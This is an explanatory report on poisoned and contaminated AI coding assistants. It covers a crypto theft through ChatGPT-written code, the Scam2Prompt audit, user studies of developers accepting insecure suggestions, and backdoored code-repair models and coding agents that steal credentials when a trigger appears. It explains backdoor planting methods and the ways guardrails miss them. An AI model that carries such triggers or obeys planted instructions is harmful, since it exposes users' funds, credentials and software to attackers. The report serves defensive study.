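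A private key is the secret number that controls a cryptocurrency wallet, and a genuine trading service doesn't need it. The user's own computer combines the key with the details of a trade to produce a signature:

signature = Sign(private key, transaction)

The service can check the signature with the matching public key but cannot work out the private key from it. A signature approves one transaction, but anyone with the private key can approve any transaction from that wallet.

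The script didn't work at first. The trader pasted the error messages back into the chat, and ChatGPT fixed the code over several rounds, but neither flagged the address. The trader ran the final version, and within 30 minutes everything in the wallet had gone to a wallet address the thief controlled.

According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, a comment in the code openly marked the data that the script would send, and the private key came next. The trader had also used their main wallet instead of a test account, and blamed the mistake on being in a hurry. An experienced programmer would probably have noticed the private key and stopped, but people who need a chatbot to write their code often lack the skills to check it.

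In *I never expected that AI stole my wallet*, Azuma (2024) reports that the trader traced the money to a wallet holding more than $100,000 in apparently stolen funds, so the thief probably had other victims, though those victims may not have used a chatbot. The trader reported the conversation to OpenAI, which had not replied by the next day.

### The campaign behind the fake service

Pump.fun had no official API for trading, so programmers relied on outside services. The genuine ones required the programmer to sign each transaction and send it to the blockchain. The fake service offered to do everything in one request, and its documentation used almost the same words as the trader. Chen and colleagues think ChatGPT recommended it because of this match. The scam also had little competition, like the false news stories that chatbots repeat when few good sources exist.

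Netcraft, which ran the test of login links, also investigated how the fake service spread. The attacker published tutorials, posted questions and answers on forums, and filled dozens of repositories on GitHub, where programmers share code. Several fake GitHub accounts with detailed biographies, profile pictures and believable coding histories promoted a trading bot that used the service. Chen and colleagues report that the fake documentation also appeared on Postman, Stack Exchange and Medium, three other sites that programmers use. GitHub quickly removed a repository that the trader reported, but the service was still running in August 2025 under a slightly different address.

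Netcraft found at least five people who had copied the malicious code into their own public projects. It calls them victims, but doesn't say whether they lost money. Some of the projects showed signs that their owners had used AI coding tools. This is weak evidence that the tools supplied the malicious code, because a programmer can use one for most of a project and still copy the trading code from a tutorial.

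Anyone who downloads and runs one of these copies may send money to the attacker, and the code now comes from a real programmer instead of a fake account. Netcraft says the copies are also feeding back into AI training, though it doesn't identify a model that learned from them.

### Where ChatGPT got the address

Yu Xian, the founder of the blockchain security company SlowMist, called the theft "AI poisoning", and several news reports repeated his explanation. Scam Sniffer, another security company, also said that scammers were polluting training data with malicious cryptocurrency code. It pointed to a GitHub account that had created several repositories in the preceding months.

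But ChatGPT probably found the fake service by searching the web. According to an editor's note in CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk*, the trader's screenshot includes a "sources" section, which ChatGPT displays after a search. The article also reports that someone had registered the fake service's domain only two months before the theft. OpenAI says the training data for GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, ends in October 2023. That is almost a year before the domain was registered, so the model could not have learned about the service in training.

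Chen and colleagues nevertheless present the theft as an example of a model reproducing malicious content from its training data. Their own table of models lists the October 2023 date. Their audit also excludes anything a model finds through a search engine, so it probably doesn't cover the theft that prompted it.

It is less clear whether the attacker was trying to influence AI models. Netcraft says the attacker designed the GitHub accounts so that AI companies would collect their code for training. Its evidence is that the accounts looked convincing, but their biography and long coding history would also reassure a human programmer. Kaspersky's *Malicious code on GitHub* describes a separate campaign of fake projects, the oldest of which had been online for about two years. Those projects infected the computers of programmers in Russia, Brazil, Turkey and elsewhere with software that stole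 passwords and cryptocurrency wallet data. Criminals therefore have reason to create fake projects even if no chatbot repeats the code.

The attacker may have been targeting both people and crawlers, since the same tutorial can reach both with no extra work. Internal messages, or pages that only a crawler would see, could show whether the attacker was targeting crawlers. Without them, there is good evidence that somebody planted the fake service to rob programmers, but not that they meant to change a model's training.

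### How the audit tested four models

Chen and colleagues built Scam2Prompt to test whether models also write scam addresses without searching the web. They started with two public blocklists of 187,555 and 119,828 addresses. Most of the sites had gone offline or had no readable text, which left 28,570 pages.

A language model then read the text of each page and wrote short programming requests about the product or service on it. One request was for code to check in for an international flight through a particular travel site. Others were for a tool to list Mac applications or a way to take credit card payments. None was for anything malicious, and a programmer who didn't know the site was a scam could plausibly have written them. Three models wrote about 265,000 requests in total.

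The team gave each request to four models released in 2024 or early 2025 and extracted every web address from the resulting code. Three commercial services that detect malicious sites checked the addresses. The team counted a program as malicious if any service flagged an address in it.

| Model | Programs written | Programs with a flagged address | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 264,013 | 11,968 | 4.5% |
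| GPT-4o-mini | 264,002 | 11,499 | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 264,061 | 10,253 | 3.9% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 264,056 | 10,093 | 3.8% |

The paper's headline figure of 4.24% is the average of twelve rates, one for each pairing of a model that wrote requests with a model that wrote code. Counting every program equally gives nearly the same result:

43,813 ÷ 1,056,132 = 4.15%

Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's two models did slightly worse because they had trained on more scam material. But the wording of the requests made a bigger difference. Across all four models, requests written by GPT-4o-mini led to flagged addresses 5.1% of the time, while those written by Llama-4-Scout did so 3.4% of the time. With Llama's requests, the gap between OpenAI's models and the other two was about 0.3 percentage points.

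The 4.24% figure is not the rate in everyday programming. Every request came from a known scam page, and the team had instructed the models to write requests that would lead a chatbot to that particular page. Most programmers never ask about such a service. If one coding request in 1,000 did, and models failed on those at the same rate, the overall rate would be:

0.001 × 0.0424 = 0.0000424, or about 1 in 24,000

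The 1 in 1,000 figure is hypothetical, and the audit did not measure the real share. Even at that low rate, an assistant answering ten million coding requests a day would write more than 400 programs daily containing a scam address. Users working on subjects that attract scammers, such as cryptocurrency trading, would be most at risk.

### The benchmark of 1,377 requests

The team next built a benchmark for comparing other models. It consists of the 3,150 requests, 1.2% of the total, for which all four models had written a flagged address.

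If the four models had failed independently of one another, they would almost never have failed together:

0.045 × 0.044 × 0.039 × 0.038 × 265,114 = 0.8 requests

So the failures had a common cause. The models may have been trained on the same scam pages, or something in the requests may have led them all to the same address.

Of the 3,150 requests, 1,991 contained a known scam address or domain and 1,159 did not. The team kept all 1,159 requests without one but only a random 400 of the others, because it is debatable whether a model should refuse to use an address the user supplied. Three reviewers then removed 182 requests that didn't call for code, such as questions about a site's fees. About half of the remaining 1,377 concern cryptocurrency and related technology. The rest cover subjects such as online shopping, finance and travel.

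Seven models released in 2025 then answered the 1,377 requests. They wrote code with a flagged address for 12.9% to 47.3% of the requests. The last column of the table includes only the 637 requests for which every model wrote code.

| Model | Requests refused | Flagged address, all 1,377 requests | Flagged address, 637 shared requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.2% | 12.9% | 22.3% |
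| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 22.0% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.4% | 34.3% | 41.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 1.3% | 43.4% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.1% | 44.4% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 0.2% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek Chat V3.1 | 0.9% | 47.3% | 49.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first largely because it refused so often. On the shared requests, the difference between it and GPT-5 was small and could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4 came third on both measures, and the other four were close together. Refusing is the right response to a request about a scam service, but the benchmark contains no requests about similar genuine services, so it does not measure how often Gemini 2.5 Pro would refuse to help a programmer with a legitimate project.

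More recent training data doesn't explain the ranking. Google says the training data for both of its models ends in January 2025, yet Flash's flagged rate was more than three times Pro's. The companies publish too little about their safety training to show what made the difference.

The 4.24% figure covers all the requests, while the figure of as much as 47.3% covers only the small fraction on which four earlier models had failed. The increase therefore does not show that newer models are more dangerous. Chen and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test and warn against using it to estimate everyday risk.

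A later test of GPT-4o gives a better comparison. The team had deliberately selected 1,377 requests that GPT-4o failed, but when they ran them again in November 2025, about two months after the main experiment, it failed only 50%. OpenAI may have improved the model in the meantime. Some of the original failures may also have been due to chance, since hosted models can give different answers to the same request even on settings meant to prevent it. Measured against GPT-4o's 50% failure rate, DeepSeek Chat V3.1 was barely better, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were considerably better.

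The published range has also changed. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen collections of test requests, describes an earlier version of the benchmark with 1,559 requests and rates from 12.7% to 43.8%. It notes that automated detectors produced the labels and that the benchmark's team did not report how closely its human reviewers agreed.

None of the seven models is among the leading ones at the end of 2026. Chen and colleagues still reported results for only these seven when they presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning that year. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* is the closest test of newer models, but it covers invented software packages instead of scam addresses. All five models it tested invented the same 104 package names, so a criminal who registered one of those names could reach users of several companies'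 assistants.

### Memory, guesswork and intent

The audited models had no web search, so each scam address came from the request, the training data or a guess. Only an address learned in training is evidence of contamination, and the audit's results don't always show where an address came from.

Some models used an address from the request. This can't explain most of the benchmark results, because three-quarters of the requests contained no known scam address. DeepSeek Chat V3.1 wrote a flagged address for 49% of those requests, compared with 43% of the requests that did contain a known scam address.

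Guesswork is harder to rule out because many of the requests named the scam service, and a model can often guess a company's address by adding a common ending to its name. In the paper's main example, the request was for code to use a Bitcoin service whose name was already in the form of a web domain. The models used that domain, sometimes with a standard prefix. One of them, Grok Code Fast 1, added a comment that it had assumed the address and that the programmer should verify it. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) describes how models also make up domains when code needs an outside library or file. In the audit, a correct guess would lead to a scam site because the request was about a scam.

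Chen and colleagues argue that the models had learned many of the addresses from their training data. The first four models had 2,029 malicious domains in common, nearly 60% of the average number each produced, although three different companies had trained them. The team thinks these companies collected the same scam pages from the public web. This is plausible because any crawler could have found the pages, but models given the same service name might also guess the same address. Testing the models with requests that describe a task without naming a service, or searching for the addresses in a public training dataset, would better distinguish the two explanations.

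Contamination is still the best explanation for at least some of the results. Just two blocklists contain hundreds of thousands of scam addresses, so it would be surprising if none had ended up in datasets of trillions of words.

The audit does not show that anyone intended this. Chen and colleagues started from sites on blocklists because they deceived human visitors, and did not examine who built those sites or why. They sometimes call the problem data poisoning, but they didn't add anything to a model's training data or find anyone who had done so to influence a model.

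Some of the sites flagged in the audit were still active but missing from both blocklists. The team reported them to MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet company that maintains one of the lists, and MetaMask confirmed 62 of them and added them to its list.

The conference summary of *Scam2Prompt* overstates the discovery when it calls these sites "previously unknown" and says they had escaped conventional security tools for over a year. At least one of the three commercial detectors had flagged each site. The claim of over a year also depends on the models having learned the addresses in training. If a model guessed an address, the site could be newer than the model.

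The team found 1,853 malicious domains in the seven models' answers to requests that contained no scam address, and 1,105 of them were on neither blocklist. Many of the sites had gone offline by the time the team checked them, and blocklists usually accept only live sites.

### Why guardrails missed the code

Companies often add a guardrail, a second model that reads requests and answers and blocks the unsafe ones. Chen and colleagues tested three guardrails on the benchmark.

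| Guardrail | Requests flagged, out of 1,377 | Malicious programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails with a Llama Nemotron safety model | 0 | 8 of 3,441 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 9 | 0 of 3,452 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 88 | 291 of 3,452 |

Even the best guardrail, Llama Guard 3, missed more than 91% of the malicious programs. The team added a category for scam addresses to the instructions for NVIDIA's guardrail, but this didn't help. Guardrails look for signs of harm in the text, such as threats or instructions for a crime. Code that sends a payment to a scammer may differ from code that pays a genuine shop only in the address, so a guardrail that doesn't recognise the address can't tell the two apart.

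Web search worked better. The team gave GPT-4o a search tool and told it to check the addresses in its code and refuse if any was unsafe. The share of requests that produced a flagged address fell from 50% to 29%:

(689 − 405) ÷ 689 = a reduction of 41%

In many of the remaining cases, the search found nothing or returned pages that didn't clearly identify the site as a scam, and GPT-4o used the address anyway. In others, GPT-4o found evidence of the scam but failed to act on it. Search can also cause the problem, as it probably did in the trader's case. A model that looks up a fake service may find the scammer's tutorials and conclude from them that the service is genuine.

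### Checking every address in generated code

Chen and colleagues recommend a separate check after the model has written the code. A simple program would extract every address, look it up in databases of malicious sites and withhold the code if it found a match. This would catch known scam sites however the model produced the address, without relying on a language model to detect them. When they wrote the paper, they knew of no commercial model that did this.

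The case for such a check is strong because the lookups take few resources and the databases already exist. But the benchmark can't show how well it would work, because the team defined a malicious address as one that its three detectors flagged. Running the same detectors on the finished code would catch 100% of the malicious programs by definition. In real use, the check could miss new sites, as any blocklist can, and the service that robbed the trader was only two months old.

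A stricter check would treat an unfamiliar address as unproven instead of safe. For code that handles money or passwords, the assistant could ask the user to confirm any domain that is new or missing from a list of trusted services. This would interrupt users more often, especially those who use small companies' services.

Checking addresses once is also not enough for code that people keep using, because a criminal may later register an invented or expired domain. A company could repeat the check each time it releases the program, or restrict the program to an approved set of addresses while it runs. Address checks don't cover software packages, which a program usually refers to by name. A malicious package can run its code as soon as someone installs it.

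A second warning sign in the trader's script was that it sent a private key to another computer, which no legitimate trading service requires. Software that checked for this could have stopped the theft even if the scam site had been too new to be recognized. Yu Xian similarly suggested that OpenAI add some form of code review to ChatGPT. Users can limit their losses by testing new code with a separate wallet that holds only a few dollars.

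## Programmers who accept insecure code from poisoned assistants

A poisoned coding assistant can write code that works but contains a vulnerability. The harm may take months to appear, whereas code that sends a private key to a thief does its damage as soon as someone runs it. The programmer accepts the flawed code, the company releases the program, and an attacker later exploits the vulnerability. The victims are usually the program's users, who may not know that anyone used an assistant. In experiments, researchers have trained models to write such flaws in response to a trigger, and most professional programmers who received flawed code from an assistant used it.

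### How code can work and still be unsafe

One of the most common flaws is missing input validation, which means that a program doesn't check whether the information it receives makes sense. Suppose a company's holiday-booking program uses this rule:

remaining days = current allowance − days requested

An employee who has 20 days of leave and requests 5 has 15 left. If the program accepts negative numbers, an employee who requests −5 days ends up with 25. Every normal request gives the right answer, so a programmer who tries the feature sees nothing wrong. One extra line that rejects numbers below 1 would fix the flaw.

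Unchecked text can cause more serious trouble. Many websites keep their records in a database and look them up with commands in a language called SQL. If a program pastes a visitor's text directly into a command, the database may treat part of that text as an instruction, which could let the visitor read or change other people's records. This is called SQL injection. The standard fix is to send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately.

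A security flaw introduced by a poisoned assistant harms someone only if an attacker can reach the program, discover the flaw and find something worth taking.

### A survey of trust in coding assistants

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey with 238 valid responses and a laboratory experiment. About nine in ten survey respondents were students, although 83% had done paid programming work.

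Nearly all respondents (95%) had used an AI coding assistant. Oh and colleagues asked separately about code completion tools, which finish the line a programmer is typing, and code generation tools, which write a whole piece of code from an English description. About 51% said they trusted completion tools "always" or "often", compared with 12% for generation tools.

The respondents mostly judged the tools by whether the code worked. Only three mentioned security as a reason to distrust them. Of those who replied to a follow-up email, 91.9% said they were unfamiliar with poisoning attacks.

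Few respondents would probably have spotted a planted flaw. When shown two short pieces of insecure code, only 8.4% found the problem in both. Respondents who reported security experience trusted the assistants more than the others did, but reported experience was only weakly related to quiz scores.

### The experiment with professional developers

For the experiment, Oh and colleagues recruited 30 professional developers from three companies. The developers had an average of ten years' programming experience. Ten used a code generation tool, ten used a code completion tool and ten had no assistant. Each group included four people who worked mainly in security. The participants didn't know that the study was about security or that the researchers had poisoned the model behind both tools.

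The participants had to imagine they were building a real application. They wrote code to encrypt social security numbers, retrieve student records from a database and look up the internet address of a domain name. For the encryption task, the poisoned model suggested writing a fixed key into the program, so anyone who saw the code could decrypt the data. It also suggested a weak encryption mode that reveals patterns by turning identical blocks of data into identical output. Its database code was open to SQL injection, and its address lookup could let an outsider run commands on the server.

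The table shows how many developers had each flaw in their finished code. The numbers in brackets show how many of them got the flaw by accepting the assistant's suggestion.

| Flaw | Generation tool | Completion tool | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 10 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (4) | 4 of 9 |
| Weak encryption mode | 8 of 10 (8) | 3 of 10 (3) | 1 of 9 |
| SQL injection | 9 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 |
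| Command injection | 7 of 10 (7) | 5 of 10 (3) | 2 of 10 |
| Total | 34 of 40 (33) | 24 of 40 (13) | 16 of 38 |

One developer without an assistant failed to complete the encryption task. All the other programs worked.

The generation group accepted the insecure suggestion 33 out of 40 times (82.5%). Survey respondents had said they trusted this type of tool less, but such statements may not reliably predict what programmers do when they have a deadline.

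The experiment does not show how much of the harm came from poisoning, because nobody used a clean assistant, and developers might have accepted insecure code from one of those too. An earlier study that Oh and colleagues cite found vulnerabilities in about 40% of programs that GitHub Copilot, a popular assistant, wrote in situations where security mattered. For SQL injection, the group without an assistant did just as badly as the group with the poisoned generation tool. The weak encryption mode is better evidence of what an attacker could achieve, because only one person chose it unprompted.

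The groups were also small, and the published significance tests overstate the certainty of the differences. The test results match a calculation that treats each developer's four outcomes as if they came from four different people. The tasks were short exercises, and no colleague reviewed the code afterwards, as might happen at work.

### Why the developers accepted the code

Most people in the generation group typed a simple request, skimmed the answer and checked that the code produced the right output. Four said they weren't confident that they understood the code. Participants generally found the tasks easy, even when they had little confidence that they understood what they had submitted.

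The completion tool did less damage, partly because its users usually searched the web before they started typing. Users who pasted in a complete example never saw the tool's suggestion, and those who retyped one often ignored the suggestion because they already knew what they wanted to write. One developer had picked a secure encryption mode but accepted the tool's suggestion of a weak one while trying to fix an unrelated error.

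Security specialists did no better overall. None of the eight specialists with an assistant used a secure encryption key, compared with two of the other twelve developers. Most knew the general risks but were less familiar with secure encryption. One said, "I don't have time to ensure the secure coding". More experienced programmers did no better either.

The developers without an assistant often wrote secure code by accident. Four followed the same web page, whose encryption example was secure. Eight avoided command injection because the function they used is safe by default and they had no reason to change the setting. Good documentation and safe defaults protected people who weren't thinking about security, and the poisoned generation tool replaced both.

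A few people in the generation group resisted some of the suggestions. One didn't open the assistant for the address lookup because she had noticed in an earlier task that it stopped her from considering other solutions. Another, a security specialist, repeatedly asked for safer code and added protections to two of the three programs, but ran out of time on the encryption key and accepted the assistant's fixed key.

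In a later experiment, programmers also rarely noticed planted flaws. Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Beware EviLLM*, asked 21 people, mostly graduate students with security training, to complete two tasks with ChatGPT. Seventeen submitted code with the planted flaw for both tasks. The researchers had tampered with the participants' accounts or browsers instead of poisoning a model. For 13 of the participants, the pasted code could differ from what ChatGPT had displayed, so their results are weaker evidence of trust in the assistant's answers.

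### What has changed since 2023

In the 2023 experiment, the completion group was safer because its members still wrote or looked up much of the code themselves. Programmers now do less of both. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used coding agents daily at work, and Google's report that agents generate 75% of its new code. Working with an agent is closer to using the generation tool, except that the agent may change many files at once and can run the code.

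*From Preventive to Reactive* (May 2026), a study of 15 professional engineers, found that those using assistants tended to consider security when reviewing code instead of when writing it. It also describes the assistants' code as plausible but incomplete on security unless the engineer explicitly asked for more.

This makes review more important, but people at companies may be doing less of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had told its developers to double their output with AI. The share of code changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. Nearly a third of changes therefore went through without human review, which the 2023 experiment also left out.

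### From poisoned autocomplete to poisoned repairs

Attackers can poison a model to suggest insecure code everywhere or only in a chosen project. Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, poisoned an early code completion model to recommend the same weak encryption mode that appeared in the later experiment. In an untargeted attack, the chance that this mode was the model's top suggestion rose from 0% to 100% across all the projects tested. In a targeted attack, it rose from 0% to 73% in the chosen project and stayed close to zero in the others. A programmer on another project could therefore test the model and wrongly conclude that it was safe.

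More recent work has used much larger models and a wider range of flaws. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) poisoned an open-weight coding model with 32 billion parameters. When the trigger was present, 95% of its completions contained a flaw caused by missing input validation. Without the trigger, the figure was 3%, close to the original model's 2%.

The 95% figure is the highest rate from tests on programs that a model wrote for the study. In similar tests, the rates for four other flaws ranged from 67% for SQL injection to 94%. On randomly selected real programs, the rates for the five flaws ranged from 1% to 83%. This variation is unsurprising because many programs never use a database or handle a visitor's text, so they offer few chances to add such a flaw.

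The poisoned model solved 80.0% of the problems in one standard coding test and 83.6% in another, while the original solved 85.4% and 90.5%. Losses of five to seven percentage points leave the model useful, but they are larger than the change a backdoor causes in many classifiers. A buyer who compared the two models' scores might notice.

In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Patrik Mada of the security company AISLE describes planting a backdoor in five open-weight code-repair models from four companies. Whenever the models fixed a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on servers and phones around the world, they also inserted a harmless marker line. The marker appeared in all 613 kernel repairs and in none of the 328 repairs to other software, and the requested fix was correct every time.

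A reviewer who checks only whether the original flaw is gone would approve such a repair. The demonstration used a harmless marker, which is easier for a model to learn than a subtle vulnerability that fits the surrounding code. Three-quarters of the kernel tests used files absent from training, but there were only four such files. AISLE also sells a product for organisations worried about this risk. The demonstration is good evidence that a model can recognise one project and behave differently there, but it doesn't show how often a real vulnerability would work or get past the kernel's own reviewers.

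As in the phishing experiments, the researchers controlled the training or supplied the poisoned data, and did not have to persuade anyone to use the model. Separately, training on insecure code can change how a model behaves in conversations unrelated to programming.

### What poisoning adds to ordinary insecure code

Clean models write a great deal of insecure code, so it is reasonable to ask why an attacker would bother to poison one. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, gave six leading coding agents 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described what the program should do and didn't mention security. Depending on the agent, between 73.6% and 91.3% of the programs worked, but at best 25.1% both worked and passed the security tests. Every agent therefore wrote working but insecure code in at least this share of tasks:

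73.6% − 25.1% = 48.5%

This rate doesn't apply to everyday programming, because Wu and colleagues chose tasks where programmers had already made a serious mistake and favoured the harder ones. But the result shows that an assistant can write dangerous code without a backdoor. People make similar mistakes. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers completed security tasks with and without Copilot. None produced a fully secure solution either way, although they knew the researchers would assess security.

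Poisoning makes the most difference when a flaw would otherwise be rare:

extra flawed programs = number of programs × (flaw rate with poisoning − flaw rate without it)

In the 2023 experiment, the rate of SQL injection was 90% in both the generation group and the group with no assistant. The rate of the weak encryption mode was 80% in the generation group and 11% in the group with no assistant. At these rates, the poisoned tool would add about 690 programs with weak encryption per 1,000, but no cases of SQL injection. The increase might be smaller when compared with a clean assistant.

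A count of flaws doesn't measure the attacker's ability to choose them. An ordinary assistant makes different mistakes at different times. Wu and colleagues gave each agent three versions of every problem, asking it to write a function, a file or a larger part of the program. The best agent handled all three securely for only 12% of the problems, so an attacker would have trouble predicting which programs contained a particular flaw. As with phishing links, poisoning lets the attacker choose a target and produce the same flaw consistently, and the attacker knows in advance which flaw to look for.

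This advantage may shrink as AI models get better at finding vulnerabilities, because an attacker who can easily search a program for accidental flaws has less reason to plant one. Planting a flaw is still more attractive when the target is unusually well protected, or when the attacker wants a flaw that standard checks are unlikely to catch.

A planted flaw could also spread after the company stops using the poisoned model. Sun and colleagues found that clean agents copy insecure patterns from the code around them. In 20 pairs of tasks from real projects, the share of secure solutions was on average about 35 percentage points lower when similar code elsewhere in the project was insecure. In a more artificial test with separate web applications, insecure neighbouring code lowered the share by only 3.4 points compared with having no neighbouring code. The researchers did not study deliberate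 attacks, but a clean agent has no way to distinguish a planted flaw from an accidental one.

### What review, testing and scanning catch

Human reviewers find familiar flaws much more often than unfamiliar ones. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to a program for managing employees' holidays. Of the 80 whose version allowed SQL injection, 52 found the flaw. Of the 66 whose version accepted a harmful negative number, only 14 found it. When warned that the code contained a vulnerability, 20 of the people who had missed the flaw found it, but the other 60 still did not.

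These results suggest how much protection a single human review might add. If developers accepted a planted flaw 82.5% of the time, as in the generation group, and a reviewer then missed it as often as in this experiment, the share that got through would be:

Familiar flaw: 0.825 × 0.35 = 29%

Unfamiliar flaw: 0.825 × 0.79 = 65%

The figures come from different experiments, so this is only a rough illustration. It still shows why an attacker would prefer a flaw that reviewers don't recognise.

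Companies can improve code review by asking reviewers to focus on security. In another experiment with 150 participants, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) found that this instruction made reviewers eight times more likely to detect vulnerabilities. Adding a checklist, even one tailored to the flaws in the code, did not significantly improve the result.

AI reviewers can also help, but they miss many flaws. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to look for bugs in their own insecure code, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. Finding and fully repairing a flaw is harder, and no combination of model and agent software did both in more than 30% of runs on the 353 tasks in *SecProbe* (2026). A company that uses the same poisoned model to write and review its code also can't rely on the review, so a model from a different source is a better reviewer.

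Ordinary tests often miss these flaws because they mostly check that valid input produces the right result. *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) describes three AI-written programs for reassembling pieces of network data. All three passed every public test, but of the 25 attacks with a clear result, 22 succeeded. The programs didn't check for overlapping pieces, and the tests never required them to reject such pieces. Tests that deliberately send bad input can find these flaws, but only if someone thinks of that input first.

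Scanners, which search code for known insecure patterns, should catch many of the flaws in these experiments. Tran and colleagues counted only flaws that a scanner called CodeQL found, so their results can't show how many it would miss. They report that the attack remained effective against a different scanner. Ryu and colleagues point out that scanners either miss flaws or raise many false alarms, and that someone still has to understand each warning.

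Telling a poisoned assistant to write secure code may have no effect. When Tran and colleagues added such instructions, the rate for missing input validation stayed at 94.9%. Retraining a smaller poisoned model on secure code didn't lower its rate for that flaw either, and lowered its rate for SQL injection only from 72% to 60%.

Rules that apply to all code, whoever wrote it, catch known flaws more dependably. A company could block weak encryption modes and fixed keys, and require database code to keep visitors' text separate from commands. Such rules would have stopped most of the insecure suggestions in the 2023 experiment, including those that security specialists accepted. They would not catch a logic mistake specific to one program, such as a holiday system that accepts a negative number of days.

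Mada recommends treating downloaded models with the same suspicion as software from strangers and preferring those with a verifiable origin. If a company later discovers that its assistant was poisoned, replacing the model will not fix the code the assistant has already written. With a record of which model wrote which code, the company would at least know where to start looking.

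## Coding agents that run an attacker's commands

A coding agent can run the code it writes, so a poisoned model can do harm before anyone reads its output. The damage depends mainly on the agent's permissions, such as which files it can read and which systems it can log in to. Researchers have built models that steal passwords or run an attacker's command while otherwise working normally. Two real attacks reported in 2026 reached coding agents through malicious files and involved no poisoned training data.

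### From a routine task to stolen credentials

The model inside an agent only writes text. A surrounding program gives it a task, runs the commands it writes and sends back the results, and the model then writes its next step. An attacker can therefore run a command by getting the model to write it. The surrounding program usually can't check whether the task needs a command, and it runs each one with the agent's permissions.

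A company may fine-tune an open-weight model on a public dataset of programming sessions, some of which an attacker has poisoned. The sessions may be recordings of earlier agents. If one of those agents obeyed instructions hidden in a web page, training on its recording can teach the new model to do the same, so a prompt injection becomes data poisoning.

The company's tests don't contain the trigger, so the new agent passes them. Months later, an engineer asks it to update a program's outdated components, and the trigger in that project activates the backdoor. The agent runs thirty ordinary commands and one that starts the attacker's software, which copies the passwords and access keys stored on the computer and sends them to the attacker. The agent finishes the update correctly, and the engineer moves on to other work.

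The stolen credentials can be worth more than the computer. A thief with the key to a cloud account may be able to read customers' data. If the thief has credentials to publish a popular software package, they can put malicious code on the computers of everyone who installs it, many of whom may never have used an AI agent.

A backdoor doesn't have to be reliable to be dangerous, because an agent does so many tasks. In Hu and colleagues' experiment on a poisoned coding agent, the average success rate for a single response could have been as low as about 3%. If an agent met the trigger in 20 tasks, and each had an independent 3% chance of producing the attacker's command, the chance of at least one success would be:

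1 − 0.97^20 = 46%

### How little it takes to alter a model

The Microsoft report by Minnich and colleagues, published on 12 November 2026, describes two ways an attacker can compromise a coding agent. The victim may train a model on a poisoned dataset or download a poisoned checkpoint. Either can let the attacker run commands remotely on the victim's computer.

A company that downloads a poisoned checkpoint may be able to compare it with a clean original. If the company instead trains its own model on a poisoned dataset, no clean version of that model exists.

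*The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, by slabb, describes a demonstration by the security company ProjectDiscovery. The company spent less than $50 planting a backdoor in a model with 7 billion weights, then ran the model in a coding agent. The agent behaved normally until the trigger appeared, and then stole credentials.

Katie Paxton-Fear's demonstration in July 2026 got more press coverage but stopped a step earlier. Paxton-Fear, the Manchester lecturer who altered an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100, is also a security advocate for Semgrep, which sells code-checking tools, TechNews reports.

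Antipov, writing for the Russian site SecurityLab, gives a fuller account. Paxton-Fear first tested whether extra training could change a model's coding style. The model learned the new style quickly and kept using it even when told directly to return to the old one. She then trained a model on ten examples of a backdoor. It began regularly writing code with a vulnerability that could let an attacker run commands remotely, even for new requests and on subjects the examples didn't cover. She found larger models easier to alter than smaller ones, as Wan and colleagues had with text classifiers.

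Some summaries overstate this result. ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026), an automated news digest, says that Paxton-Fear manipulated a model "to execute remote code". Antipov reports that the model wrote code containing a flaw. Someone would still have to run that code where an attacker could reach it, and the attacker would then have to exploit the flaw. An agent with permission to release software could deploy the code itself, but Paxton-Fear didn't test that. Antipov gives no figure for how often the flaw appeared.

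Paxton-Fear's ten examples can't be compared directly with the 250 documents that Anthropic and its partners needed whatever the size of the model. She started with a finished model that could already write code, and she controlled the extra training. The 250 documents had to influence a model while it was learning from billions of words of other text.

Other researchers have also needed little time and hardware. Mada, working alone, planted backdoors in five code-repair models using one graphics processor for between 14 minutes and a few hours per model. An attacker's main difficulty is therefore getting people to use the altered model. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reported in July that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in any widely used open model. It also argues that nobody has a reliable way to detect such poisoning,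 so the lack of evidence is only modestly reassuring.

### Whether a file check would expose the change

The essay drew a sharp reply from the security blog flyingpenguin. *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* argues mainly that a maliciously fine-tuned model is a new file, and that the software industry solved the problem of recognising altered files years ago. The reply addresses Semgrep's general argument, but its point applies equally to Paxton-Fear's experiment.

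The solution uses a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single weight changes the hash. A publisher can sign a model, which lets users confirm that the file came from that publisher and that nobody has changed it since. A company can also pin a version by recording its hash and refusing to load any file with a different one. If Paxton-Fear had replaced a company's pinned model with her own, hers would not have loaded.

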